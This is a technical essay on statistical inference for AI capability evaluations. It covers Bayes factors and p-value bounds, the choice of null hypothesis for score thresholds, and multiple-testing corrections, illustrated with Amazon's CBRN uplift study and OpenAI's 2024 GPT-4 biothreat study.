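Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, compare "p below .05" to the reading on a weighing scale that has stuck at 100 and is flashing a light to show it. The flashing 100 means the object weighs at least 100 and perhaps far more, while an ordinary 100 means it weighs 100. If a heavy object would count against the null hypothesis, the flashing reading is the stronger evidence.

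Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who defends significance tests, makes a closely related point in *Frequentstein's Bride* (2017). She considers a result 1.96 standard errors above zero, just enough for significance at the .025 level, and an alternative 4.96 standard errors above zero. The power against that alternative is .999, and dividing .999 by .025 gives odds of 40 to 1 in its favor. Mayo and the Bayesians both reject these odds, though they disagree about much else. The result is closer to zero than to the alternative, and the Bayes factor for the exact result favors the null hypothesis by about 13 to 1.

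An AI evaluation should report the exact p-value or, better still, the number of correct answers, because a reader who knows only that a result was "significant at .05" can't tell 165 correct answers from 190.

### How far the true figure is from the bound

A Bayes factor of .39 for 165 correct answers is usually too generous to the claim that the model has improved, because it comes from the most damaging alternative in the class. More ordinary alternatives leave the null hypothesis in better shape:

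| If the true score is not 50%, it is | Bayes factor for 165 correct | Null at even prior odds | Bayes factor for 177 correct | Null at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the observed score (55% or 59%) | .22 | 18% | .0075 | 0.7% |
| Anywhere from 50% to 60%, equally likely | .34 | 25% | .017 | 1.6% |
| *Sellke–Bayarri–Berger bound* | *.39* | *28%* | *.020* | *2.0%* |
| Anywhere from 50% to 75%, equally likely | .81 | 45% | .027 | 2.6% |
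| Anywhere from 50% to 100%, equally likely | 1.6 | 62% | .053 | 5.1% |

With the widest alternative, 165 correct answers are evidence that the update did nothing, even though the result is significant. Most scores this alternative allows, such as 70% or 90%, fit a result of 55% much worse than 50% does.

Two rows fall below the bound. An alternative concentrated on the observed score falls far below it, but nobody could have honestly chosen that alternative before seeing the data. Berger and Delampady give a similar example, a test of extrasensory perception in which someone guesses 220 of 400 coin flips correctly, also 55%, for a two-sided p-value of about .05. That result is at most 7.5 times as probable under any alternative as under pure guessing, and at most about 2.5 times as probable under the class of alternatives they prefer.

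The alternative spread from 50% to 60% is quite sensible, and it gives a result slightly below the bound. Sellke finds that this can happen in one-sided tests with flat alternatives, by a margin that approaches 36% for extremely small p-values. He considers the formula a good rule of thumb for tests based on normally distributed data, and an evaluator should not rely on its second decimal place.

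Berger and Sellke worked out how the minimum probability changes with the alternatives someone is willing to allow. Their figures are for two-sided tests at even prior odds:

| Alternatives allowed | p = .05 | p = .01 | p = .001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any at all | 12.8% | 3.5% | 0.44% |
| Symmetric around the null value | 22.7% | 6.8% | 0.88% |
| Symmetric, and less likely further from the null value | 29.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
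| Normal curves centered on the null value | 32.1% | 13.3% | 2.35% |
| *Sellke–Bayarri–Berger bound* | *28.9%* | *11.1%* | *1.84%* |

The main reason to trust the formula is that it nearly matches the third row. It does not give a lower bound for the class of all symmetric alternatives, whose smallest Bayes factor at p = .05 is .294, below the formula's .407. But that class includes alternatives that put all their weight on two points, one on each side of the null value, and few people would believe in such an alternative before seeing the data.

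A legitimate alternative hypothesis can still cover only a narrow range of effects. Sellke describes researchers who run a formal test only after preliminary data look promising. Suppose the real effects in the cases they go on to test are all between 1.5 and 2 standard errors. A one-sided p-value of .04 then multiplies the odds against the null hypothesis by at least 4.48, which is more than the formula's maximum of 2.86. In the running example, these effects correspond to true scores between about 54.3% and 55.8%. The same could happen if a developer runs the full evaluation only when a quick trial suggests a gain of about five points. The bound would then understate the evidence that the model had improved.

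For a best guess instead of a bound, Sellke suggests taking three quarters of the maximum evidence against the null hypothesis. This works for p-values from .05 to .001 when a true alternative would give the test about a 50% chance of reaching significance at a level between .05 and .01. At even prior odds, the probability of the null hypothesis is then about 35% for p = .05, 14% for p = .01 and 2.4% for p = .001.

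Sellke also argues that when the evidence could plausibly multiply the odds against the null hypothesis by anything from 2 to 7, scientists should use the 2, because a null hypothesis should be presumed true until proven false. That presumption is reasonable when the claim is that a new drug works, but it is harder to defend when the null hypothesis is that a model has gained no dangerous ability. A high lower bound on the probability of the null hypothesis shows that the test has not established a gain, but it does not show that the model is safe.

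### What sample size changes

The formula uses only the p-value, so it gives the same bound for 10 items as for 30,000. Held (2017), in *What's the evidence?*, describes research with Manuela Ott on how the maximum evidence depends on sample size. In linear models, where the noise has to be estimated from the data, they found that the same p-value can carry more evidence when the sample is smaller.

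In Sellke's calculations for the t-test, the standard test of an average when the noise is unknown, the evidence against the null hypothesis at p = .001 can exceed the formula's maximum by about 25% with 11 observations and normal alternatives. With four observations, it can be more than 2.5 times the maximum. The formula holds at p = .05 with 11 or more observations and at p = .001 with 20 or more. With two observations, Berger and Sellke find a minimum probability of 6.4% for the null hypothesis at p = .05, almost as low as the p-value.

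This matters little for 300 unrelated items, because the null hypothesis fixes the amount of noise. It can matter when the items come in a few large groups. If an evaluator averages the results within each of 12 code repositories and runs a t-test on the averages, the test has only 12 observations, and the formula may understate the strength of a very small p-value.

For a fixed alternative, the same p-value is weaker evidence against the null hypothesis when the sample is larger. On a 3,000-item test, a score of 51.5% (1,546 correct answers) has almost the same p-value as 165 out of 300. If a true score other than 50% could be anywhere from 50% to 60%, the Bayes factor rises from .34 for the small test to about 1.1 for the large one, which slightly favors the null hypothesis. This is because most true scores in that range would have produced more than 51.5% on a test that precise. Berger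 and Sellke show that, with a standard wide prior and even odds, a two-sided p-value of .05 leaves the null hypothesis with a probability of 52% after 50 observations and 82% after 1,000.

A larger test also narrows what counts as a precise null. "No change" means that any change in the model's true score is negligible, since nobody expects an update to leave the score at exactly 50%. Sellke and colleagues accept a single value as a stand-in for the negligible range if that range extends less than a quarter of a standard error each way. A quarter of a standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 300 items but only 0.23 with 3,000. If the developer regards any change under half a point as negligible, "no change" is a precise null only on the smaller test.

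### Objections to judging p-values by Bayes factors

Critics object most often to the prior. The calculations at even odds put a probability of one half on a single value and spread the other half over all other values. Casella and Berger (Roger Berger, not Sellke's collaborator James Berger) doubt that this is impartial in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (1987). Mayo, in *The “P-values overstate the evidence against the null” fallacy* (2017), quotes their stronger charge that it biases the prior toward the null hypothesis "as much as possible". On this view, the p-value is fine, and it conflicts with the probability of the null hypothesis because the prior puts so much probability on one value.

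Berger and Delampady reply that some hypotheses deserve a lump of prior probability, such as the claim that vitamin C has no more than a negligible effect on colds. They also calculate what prior probability would let a two-sided p-value of .05 mean a 5% chance that the null hypothesis is true. If the alternatives are spread symmetrically around the null value and are less likely further from it, the prior probability of the null hypothesis would have to be 11% or less. The Bayes factor does not depend on the size of the lump.

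That last reply only partly succeeds. The Bayes factor still compares one exact value with an average over many others, which makes sense only if there is a reason to single out that value. A developer who has made a minor update has such a reason, because "no real change" is a likely outcome. A developer testing a new model against a score threshold of 50% usually has no such reason, because the model's true score is no more likely to be 50% than 49% or 51%.

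Mayo also objects, in *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016), that the recommended priors can turn a highly significant result into support for the null hypothesis. This happens in the running example when the alternative extends to 100%. The objection to that alternative is a good one, because few updates could plausibly take a model from 50% to 95%. It has less force against the bound, which uses the alternative in its class that counts most against the null hypothesis and can never favor the null.

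Statisticians disagree more fundamentally about whether Bayes factors are the right standard. In *Do P-Values Exaggerate the Evidence?* (2018), Mayo first responds to the charge that p-values overstate the evidence by asking what "overstating" means. A p-value describes how a test behaves when the null hypothesis is true, and it was never supposed to equal a posterior probability. Berger and Sellke answer that people run tests to find out whether hypotheses are true, and that most nonspecialists read the p-value as the probability of the null hypothesis. Both sides have a point. A regulator needs error rates to know how often a testing procedure raises false alarms, but a developer who wants to know whether a particular update made a model more capable needs a probability, which the p-value alone doesn't supply.

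A more practical defense is that experienced users learn how much evidence a p-value of .05 carries in their own field. Berger and Delampady doubt this, because the amount changes with the sample size, the kind of data, the rule for stopping data collection and the type of null hypothesis. But the same objection applies to any formula that uses only the p-value, including −e·p·ln(p). Sellke and colleagues concede part of this, recommending the formula most firmly when nobody has a specific alternative hypothesis in mind, and a full Bayes factor when somebody does.

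AI developers are often in the second situation. A developer whose past updates raised scores on the same evaluation by between 0 and 10 points already has a reasonable alternative hypothesis, and can calculate the Bayes factor of .34 directly instead of relying on the bound of .39.

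## Choosing the null hypothesis for a threshold question

The lower bound of 28% holds for a precise null, such as "the update left the model's true score at 50%". A developer with a new model and a score threshold of 50% usually wants to reject the broader null that the true score is at or below 50%. This one-sided null includes 49%, 45% and 10% as well as 50%, and −e·p·ln(p) is not a lower bound for it. Sellke and colleagues write that their results "apply primarily to such precise hypotheses". Their example of an imprecise hypothesis, that a treatment's average effect is less than zero, has the same form as the hypothesis that a true score is below a threshold.

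An evaluator calculates the p-value at a true score of 50% under either null, so it is .047 for both. The probability that the null hypothesis is true ranges from 4% to 62%, depending on which null and prior the evaluator chooses.

### Why the bound fails for a one-sided null

The bound assumes that p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true. That is nearly right for a model with a true score of exactly 50%, which gets 165 or more items right 4.7% of the time. But a model at 49% does so only 2.2% of the time, one at 48% only 0.9% of the time, and one at 45% about 3 times in 10,000. The p-value is still valid for the one-sided null, because the false-alarm rate never exceeds 5%. However, if the null includes scores well below the threshold, small p-values are rarer under it than the bound assumes, so a p-value of .047 is stronger evidence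 against it than the bound implies.

The size of the error depends on how far below the line the null hypothesis reaches. In this table, the alternative is always that the true score is anywhere from 50% to 60%, with all values equally likely:

| True scores under the null hypothesis, equally likely | Bayes factor for 165 correct | Null at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | .34 | 25% |
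| 49% to 50% | .25 | 20% |
| 47% to 50% | .14 | 12% |
| 45% to 50% | .09 | 8% |
| 40% to 50% | .045 | 4% |

The bound of .39 is close to the Bayes factor in the top row and more than eight times too high in the bottom row. In a dangerous-capability test, this error understates the evidence that a model is past the threshold.

Berger and Delampady found the same decline for null hypotheses that extend equally far in both directions. When they held the p-value at .05 and widened the null, the null's lowest possible probability at even prior odds fell from 29% toward 5%. They stress that this results from the width of the null, not from whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. Testing "exactly 50%" against "above 50%" is one-sided, but the null is precise, so the p-value still makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For that case, Casella and Berger report that with normally distributed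 data and a one-sided p-value of .05, the null has a probability of at least 21% at even prior odds, whatever the alternative.

### When the p-value matches the probability

Casella and Berger asked whether the gap between p-values and posterior probabilities also appears when the null hypothesis is "at or below zero". They considered priors that are symmetric around zero with a single peak there, and so treat both sides alike. For normally distributed data, they proved that the lowest posterior probability these priors can give the null hypothesis equals the p-value.

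The running example shows why. Suppose the prior is flat over a very wide range. After a score of 55%, the evaluator's beliefs about the true score form a normal curve centered on 55%, with a standard deviation of 2.89 points. The probability that the model is not past the threshold is the area of this curve below 50%. The p-value is the area above 55% under an identical curve centered on 50%. Each area begins 5 points from the center of its curve, so both are .042. (The exact binomial p-value is .047, as before.)

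With a normal prior centered on 50%, the probability that the model is not past the line is about 5% if the prior's standard deviation is 10 points, 7% if it is 5 points and 11% if it is 3 points. The probability rises because a narrower prior pulls the estimate of the true score back toward the line. The p-value is therefore at the low end of the range, where the model is most likely to be past the line. James Dickey, in a comment published with the paper, thought this helped the critics of p-values, because reasonable priors all give the null hypothesis a higher probability than the p-value. Casella and Berger replied that the p-value is at least on the edge of the range that reasonable priors give, whereas for a precise null it is far outside. They had also found cases, such as data with very heavy tails, where the p-value falls inside the range.

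Another commenter, John Pratt, objected that a lower bound says little about where the probability actually is, especially since real opinions are rarely symmetric. He thought the more useful fact was that the two numbers are usually close in one-sided problems, provided the sample is not small and the prior is not "jagged". Casella and Berger had a formula for one kind of jaggedness, a jump in the prior at the line. If a very wide prior is r times as high just below the line as just above it, the posterior odds are

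r × p / (1 − p)

If the prior odds are 10 to 1 against the model being past the threshold (r = 10) and p = .042, the probability that the model is not past the threshold is about 30%. So even with a one-sided null, a developer who starts out strongly doubting that a model is past the threshold can't read the p-value as the probability that it isn't.

Their claim that a precise null is biased comes from a related argument. The one-sided null covers every score at or below 50%, and its prior can be spread over those scores in different ways. If the alternative is held fixed, the null is most probable after 165 correct answers when all of its prior is on 50%, because any lower score makes 165 less likely. The precise null is therefore the most favorable version of the one-sided null.

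### The reply from the other side

Berger and Sellke accepted the theorem and wrote that it "pounds another nail into the coffin of P values". They argued that a measure of evidence should mean roughly the same thing wherever people use it. A one-sided p-value of .05 often corresponds to a probability near 5% that the null hypothesis is true, but for a precise null they would multiply the p-value by 10 or more to get that probability. Null hypotheses of intermediate width need a multiplier in between.

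They also suggested, "only halfheartedly", that most one-sided questions should not be tests at all. Someone comparing two treatments usually wants to know how much better one of them is, which calls for an estimate or a decision analysis. This is partly true of AI evaluations, since a developer should care whether a model is at 51% or 90%. But a developer that has promised safeguards at a certain threshold also has to say whether the model is past it. The reply does not show that the one-sided null is wrong for that question.

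An evaluator who wants a Bayes factor for a one-sided null without choosing a prior might use a flat prior with no limits for each hypothesis. Such a prior has no definite height, so the Bayes factor can contain an arbitrary constant. Berger and Mortera, in *Default Bayes Factors for Non-Nested Hypothesis Testing* (1999), study several ways around this and compare them with the p-value in one-sided tests of normal data. One is the fractional Bayes factor, which uses a small fraction of the data to make the prior usable and the rest to compare the hypotheses. If that fraction is 1/300, or one item's worth of data in the running example, the null has a probability of just under 5% at even prior odds, close to the p-value. For most of their examples, Berger and Mortera also derive the ordinary prior that would give about the same answer in large samples, so a user can check whether that prior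 is believable.

The dispute has narrowed since 1987. In *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, Berger (2003) says the conflict arises mainly with precise hypotheses. He grants that p-values and objective posterior probabilities would often be similar for one-sided hypotheses, although he cites his paper with Mortera as an alternative view.

### The same p-value from three polls

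C. N. Morris, another commenter on Casella and Berger, showed that the agreement they found between p-values and posterior probabilities can fail in an ordinary one-sided problem. In his example, a candidate wants to know whether more than half of voters support him. His party received between 40% and 60% of the vote in past elections for the office, so Morris used a normal prior centered on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. He then compared three polls with nearly identical p-values.

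Berger and Sellke reworked the example with a precise null. They imagined two new treatments that may well be equally ineffective, gave that possibility a prior probability of one half, and used Morris's prior for the rest. The last row of the table applies both priors to the running example:

| Result | One-sided p-value | Probability of "at or below 50%" | Probability of "exactly 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
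| 15 of 20 | .021 | 20% | 44% |
| 115 of 200 | .020 | 4.7% | 30% |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | .021 | 2.4% | 39% |
| 165 of 300 | .047 | 7% | 39% |

For the one-sided null, the posterior probability of the null approaches the p-value as the poll gets larger. Morris explained that 15 out of 20 would be surprising even for a winning candidate. If true support were 55%, a poll of 20 would show 75% or more only 5.7% of the time, so the result does little to distinguish a winning candidate from a losing one. He concluded that a one-sided p-value is close to the posterior probability only when the test has good power against the alternatives people expect.

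The 300-item test has a power of 52% against a true score of 55%, which is moderate. Morris's formula makes the correction easy. For a prior centered on the line with standard deviation τ, and a score with standard error s, the evaluator multiplies the number of standard errors above the line by

C = √(τ² / (τ² + s²))

and looks up the result in a normal table. Here τ is 5 and s is 2.89, so C is .87. The score of 55% counts as 1.5 standard errors above the line instead of 1.73, and the probability is 7% instead of 4%.

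When the null is precise, a larger poll does not bring its probability down to the p-value. Berger and Sellke point out that the poll of 2,000 has power near 1 against true support of 55%, yet the probability that support is exactly 50% is still 39%. High power makes the p-value a good guide to the null's probability only when the threshold value is no more plausible beforehand than the values near it.

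### One score, four answers

Four calculations for 165 correct answers out of 300 show how much depends on these choices.

With a one-sided null and a flat prior from 0 to 100%, the posterior is the beta distribution from earlier, and 4.2% of its probability lies at or below 50%.

If a precise null hypothesis starts at even prior odds, it still has at least a 28% probability of being true after a p-value of .047. The Bayes factor in favor of the null is at least −e × .047 × ln(.047), or .39, which gives a probability of at least .39 ÷ 1.39, or 28%.

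The evaluator can replace the bound with a specific alternative, such as a true score anywhere from 50% to 100%. A model at exactly 50% has a 1.03% chance of getting exactly 165 right. Averaged over the alternative, the chance is 0.64%. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.03 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6 in favor of the null hypothesis. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the null hypothesis now has a probability of 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or 62%.

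Finally, suppose the null is one-sided but the developer expects the new model to resemble a weaker predecessor. The prior is a normal curve centered on 45% with a standard deviation of 3 points. To combine it with the score, the evaluator weights each by 1 over its variance, which is 1/3² = .111 for the prior and 1/2.89² = .120 for the score:

(.111 × 45 + .120 × 55) / (.111 + .120) = 50.2

The posterior is centered on 50.2%, with a standard deviation of 1/√0.231, or 2.08 points. The threshold is 0.09 standard deviations below the center, so there is a 46% probability that the model is not past it.

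| Null hypothesis | Prior on true scores | Null before the test | Bayes factor | Null after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below 50% | Flat from 0 to 100% | 50% | .044 | 4.2% |
| Exactly 50% | Any alternative the bound allows | 50% | At least .39 | At least 28% |
| Exactly 50% | Alternative flat from 50% to 100% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| At or below 50% | Normal, centered on 45% | 95% | .043 | 46% |

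The 4.2% and the 62% differ only in the null hypothesis. Their alternative is the same, since a flat prior from 0 to 100% is also flat from 50% to 100%. The chance of 165 correct answers is 1.03% under a null concentrated on 50%, about 37 times the 0.03% chance under a null spread evenly from 0 to 50%.

The 28% and the 62% share a null hypothesis and differ only in the alternative.

The two one-sided calculations have almost identical Bayes factors, so the test provides the same evidence in both, multiplying the odds that the model is past the line by about 23. The developer who began at even odds ends up nearly certain that the model is past the line, while the one who began at a 5% probability ends up at 54%. Applying the precise-null bound to the second developer's prior would give a probability of at least 89% that the model is not past the line, when the right figure for that prior is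 46%.

### What a predecessor's score should count for

A developer usually has some idea of how a new model will score before testing it, and the last model's result is an obvious place to start. These figures keep the prior's standard deviation at 3 points and move its center:

| Center of the prior | Not past the line, before the test | After 165 correct | After 177 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
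| 40% | 99.96% | 86% | 53% |
| 45% | 95% | 46% | 14% |
| 48% | 75% | 22% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 1% |

With a prior centered on 40%, even a result with p = .0011 doesn't settle whether the model is past the threshold. That seems hard to defend for a new model, and it probably results from the prior's narrow spread of 3 points.

The prior's 3-point spread has to cover both the uncertainty in the predecessor's score and the real difference between the two models. If the predecessor scored 45% on 300 items, the standard error of its score is 2.87 points, which leaves less than one point for the real difference. The prior therefore suits a minor update but not a new generation of model, because it assumes almost no real difference when that is what the evaluation is meant to detect.

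If real differences between successive models have a standard deviation of 5 points, the total spread is about 5.8 points, and the chance that the model is not past the line falls from 46% to 12%. If each new model has also gained about 5 points on average, the prior should be centered on 50%, and the chance falls to 6%. (These calculations treat the two scores as independent, so they need adjusting if both models took the same 300 items.)

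The shape of the prior also matters, because a lump of prior probability keeps the null hypothesis plausible only when it is close enough to the line to explain the score. Suppose the developer knows the predecessor's true score is 45% and thinks there is an even chance that the new model is no better. Otherwise, the new model's true score is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 65%. Like a precise null, this prior puts a large lump of probability on a single score, and it gives the model a 62% chance of not being past the line. After 165 correct answers, that chance falls to about 5%, because a model with a true score of 45% gets 165 right so rarely that the result practically rules out the lump.

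A developer should base the prior on how much scores have changed between earlier models, and write it down before the test. After a worrying result, the developer could easily find a predecessor weak enough to justify dismissing the result.

### Which null fits which question

A precise null fits when there is a real chance that the true value is at, or extremely close to, one particular number.

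"No better than chance" can meet this condition. If every item has two options, a model that knows nothing about the subject has a true score of 50%, and many models may know nothing about a specialized subject. But Berger and Delampady warn that even in a test of extrasensory perception, small biases in the experiment usually prevent the null value from being exactly right. In a multiple-choice test, a model that knows no biology could score 52% if the correct option tends to be the longest.

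With 300 items, a null hypothesis of exactly 50% accuracy can stand in for a range of only about 0.7 percentage points either side. Spreading the null evenly from 49.3% to 50.7% changes the probability of 165 correct answers by about 2%. A bias in the items that could raise the accuracy of a model without the tested knowledge to 52% would take it well outside this range, so the evaluator should fix the items or change the null value.

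"No change from the predecessor we already cleared" is a precise null, a difference of zero, when the developer has only compressed a model or fine-tuned it for an unrelated purpose. In the earlier comparison with a predecessor that got 150 right, the p-value was .11 when the scores were treated as unrelated and .042 when they were compared item by item. At even prior odds, the bound means the probability of "no change" is at least 40% for the first p-value and at least 27% for the second.

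Rejecting the null hypothesis of "no change from the predecessor" does not show that a model is past a threshold. A model that scores 45% when its predecessor scored 35% has clearly improved, but it is still below a 50% threshold. Failing to reject that null is reassuring only if the predecessor was well below the threshold.

The null hypothesis "access to the model gives no uplift" applies to tests in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Zero uplift is realistic if the model only repeats what participants could find with a search engine. But if the developer's capability threshold requires a large uplift, such as doubling the success rate, the null should instead be the one-sided claim that the uplift is at or below that amount.

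A one-sided null also suits most score thresholds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, a model's true score is no more likely to be 0.221, Anthropic's threshold, than 0.215 or 0.23. The evaluator should state a prior for the whole range of true scores and calculate the probability that the true score is above the threshold, which can be done without the bound.

A developer unsure which null fits can ask its evaluators, before they see the results, to sketch their beliefs about the model's true score. If most of them draw a spike at the threshold, the null should be precise, and if they draw a smooth hump, it should be one-sided. An objection by Stephen Vardeman, another commenter on Casella and Berger, suggests this test. He doubted that any scientist asked to sketch their beliefs about a physical constant would draw a spike at one value. Berger and Sellke answered that people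 do hold beliefs with such a spike about whether vitamin C affects colds.

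## Allowing for many tests, model snapshots and repeated looks

The calculations so far treat 165 correct answers as the developer's only result. In practice it is one of many scores, and each additional test raises the chance that at least one score looks alarming by luck.

Suppose a developer runs twenty evaluations, five in each of four risk domains, and the model sits exactly at the score threshold on all of them. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − .95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer runs all twenty on three training snapshots (copies of the model saved at different points in training), each with ten prompting set-ups, that makes 600 tests, and about 30 would be significant by chance.

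This is the worst case, because every true score is exactly at the threshold. A model with a true score of 45% reaches 165 correct answers about 3 times in 10,000, so twenty such tests would raise a false alarm about 0.6% of the time. The problem is serious for a model that is close to several thresholds at once, which is also when the developer most needs the tests.

### Picking the best of several set-ups

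Evaluators have good reason to try several prompts and tools, because a clumsy prompt can hide an ability that a determined attacker would find. But the highest of ten scores reflects luck as well as the quality of the set-up. If the model's true score is 50% under all ten set-ups, and each gets its own 300 items, there is a 40% chance that at least one result is significant at the .05 level. The highest of the ten scores averages 54.4%, nearly the 55% of the running example.

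Running all ten set-ups on the same items reduces the problem, because the scores then rise and fall together. With a correlation of .5 between them, the chance of a false alarm is about 25% and the best score averages 53.1%.

The evaluator can correct for the ten attempts by testing each at .005, which requires 173 correct answers out of 300 (57.7%). Alternatively, the evaluator can use 100 items to choose the set-up and test only the winner on the other 200, at the ordinary .05 level. That requires 113 correct answers (56.5%), though 100 items may not be enough to find the best set-up. The evaluator can also adjust the winning score downward. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of inflated winning scores on leaderboards (the "winner's curse"), finds that a correction based on resampling reduces the inflation but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank.

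Snapshots raise a different problem, because each is a slightly different model and the true score may be rising. If the 300 items happen to suit this family of models, every snapshot will score too high, so three significant results on the same items are much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. Similarly, three low scores may all come from one unlucky choice of items. Reserving some items for the final model avoids both mistakes.

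### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each p-value must be at or below .05/20, or .0025, to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

This correction greatly reduces the test's power. On the 300-item test, a model needs 175 correct answers instead of 165. A model with a true score of 60% would reach 175 only 74% of the time, compared with 97% for 165. For a model with a true score of 55%, the chance of passing falls from 52% to 13.5%. Correcting for all 600 tests would raise the required score to about 61%, and a model with a true score of 60% would fail more than half the time.

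Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with .05 divided by the number of tests, the next with .05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method applies a looser standard by limiting the false discovery rate, which is the average share of declared results that are false alarms. With five tests, the evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them, in that order, with limits of .01, .02, .03, .04 and .05. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value within its own limit and rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

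Here are five invented tests, one of them the running example:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| .004 | .01 | .01 | .01 |
| .012 | .01 | .0125 | .02 |
| .028 | .01 | .0167 | .03 |
| .047 | .01 | .025 | .04 |
| .30 | .01 | .05 | .05 |
| *Declared past the line* | *1* | *2* | *3* |

Without a correction, four of the five would pass.

Controlling the false discovery rate suits a long list of leads that someone will check later. It suits threshold decisions less well, because clear results in some domains make it easier for a borderline result in another to count as significant. If the first four p-values had been .0001, the limit for the fifth would be the full .05. A developer deciding whether to add chemical safeguards has no reason to relax the standard just because the model is clearly past the cybersecurity threshold.

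Corrections can also be too strict. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives guidance for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against routine Bonferroni corrections when the comparisons share items. Ten closely correlated tests give far fewer than ten separate chances of a false positive, but Bonferroni still divides the significance threshold by ten.

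### Multiplicity in the prior

A Bayesian leaves the evidence from each test alone and allows for the number of tests in the prior. The Sellke–Bayarri–Berger bound shows how. For a precise null and a result that only just survives correction for twenty tests, the smallest Bayes factor is

−e × .0025 × ln(.0025) = .041

At even prior odds, the null hypothesis keeps a probability of at least 3.9%. The formula uses the raw p-value of .0025. Some software instead reports an adjusted p-value, here 20 × .0025 = .05. Entering that value would give a Bayes factor of .41.

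Prior odds of 1 to 1 are hard to defend for each of twenty nulls. Suppose each null says that a minor update left one ability unchanged. A developer who gives each null an independent 50% chance of being true implies only about a one-in-a-million chance that the update changed none of the twenty abilities. If the developer instead thinks there is a 50% chance that nothing changed, each null needs a prior probability of .5 to the power 1/20, which is 96.6%, or odds of 28 to 1. A p-value of .0025 lowers those odds to no less than 1.15 to 1, so it is still at least 54% likely that the ability tested did not change. With a p-value of .05, the uncorrected threshold, it would be at least 92% likely.

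So a result can remain significant after a Bonferroni correction and still be more likely than not a false alarm. The number of tests affects that probability only through how plausible each change was beforehand. With a one-sided null and a smooth prior, running nineteen unrelated evaluations does not change the probability that a model's true accuracy is at or below 50%. For a model with 165 correct answers, that probability is still 4.2% under the flat prior.

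Dangerous abilities are also unlikely to be independent. A model that has become much better at virology has probably improved at chemistry too. If the prior links these domains, a strong result in one raises the probability that the model has improved in the others, which no correction of p-values does.

### Any test over the line, or every test

Whether the evaluator needs to correct for multiple tests depends on how the developer combines the results. If the developer declares the model past the threshold when any one test is positive, each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the evaluator needs to correct for the number of tests.

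If a model is declared past the threshold only when every test is significant, no correction for multiple tests is needed. Suppose a model is truly past the threshold on four tests and exactly on it for the fifth. A false alarm still requires it to pass the fifth test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The main risk with this rule is missing a model that is past the threshold on every test. Five independent tests with 52% power each will all be significant only 4% of the time, and with 97% power each, only 86% of the time.

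The same results can therefore lead to opposite declarations. Mythos 5.1 was above the line on two of Anthropic's CB-1 tests and below it on a third, so it is past the threshold under an "any" rule but not under an "every" rule.

Real rules often mix the two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

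The study counted a model's help as material uplift if any metric showed it, so it used a Bonferroni correction across metrics. Within each metric, the gain had to appear in both new and revised plans. Because both comparisons had to show the gain, this requirement needed no correction. The gain also had to be at least 10% of the metric's range, so that a trivial difference in a large sample would not count as uplift. Only the radiological domain met the standard. In the chemical domain, revised plans improved on operational measures, but there was no uplift on technical measures.

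Amazon then added safeguards for the radiological domain, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Some of the drop could be due to chance, because results selected for crossing a threshold tend to be higher than the true value. Retesting the unmodified model alongside the modified one would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

This choice of which results to correct for was the central issue in an early 2024 dispute over OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study, the largest of its kind at the time, tested whether GPT-4, then the company's leading model, helped people find information for making a biological threat.

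OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. The experts' version of GPT-4 was a research model that did not refuse dangerous questions.

Everyone completed five tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

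Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests for every combination of metric, task and cohort, applied a Bonferroni correction and found no significant difference. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

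Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them means testing each at the .001 level. With 25 people in each group, a test at that level has 80% power only if GPT-4 raises scores by about 1.2 standard deviations. At the .05 level, 0.7 standard deviations would be enough for the same power. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only that metric and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

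Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the footnote revealed the study's error. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which a researcher tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever one worked. This study had one obvious hypothesis, that people with GPT-4 would be more accurate, and a single test on the combined accuracy scores would have given a significant result. He called the error the opposite of p-hacking because he thought a needless correction had hidden a real signal.

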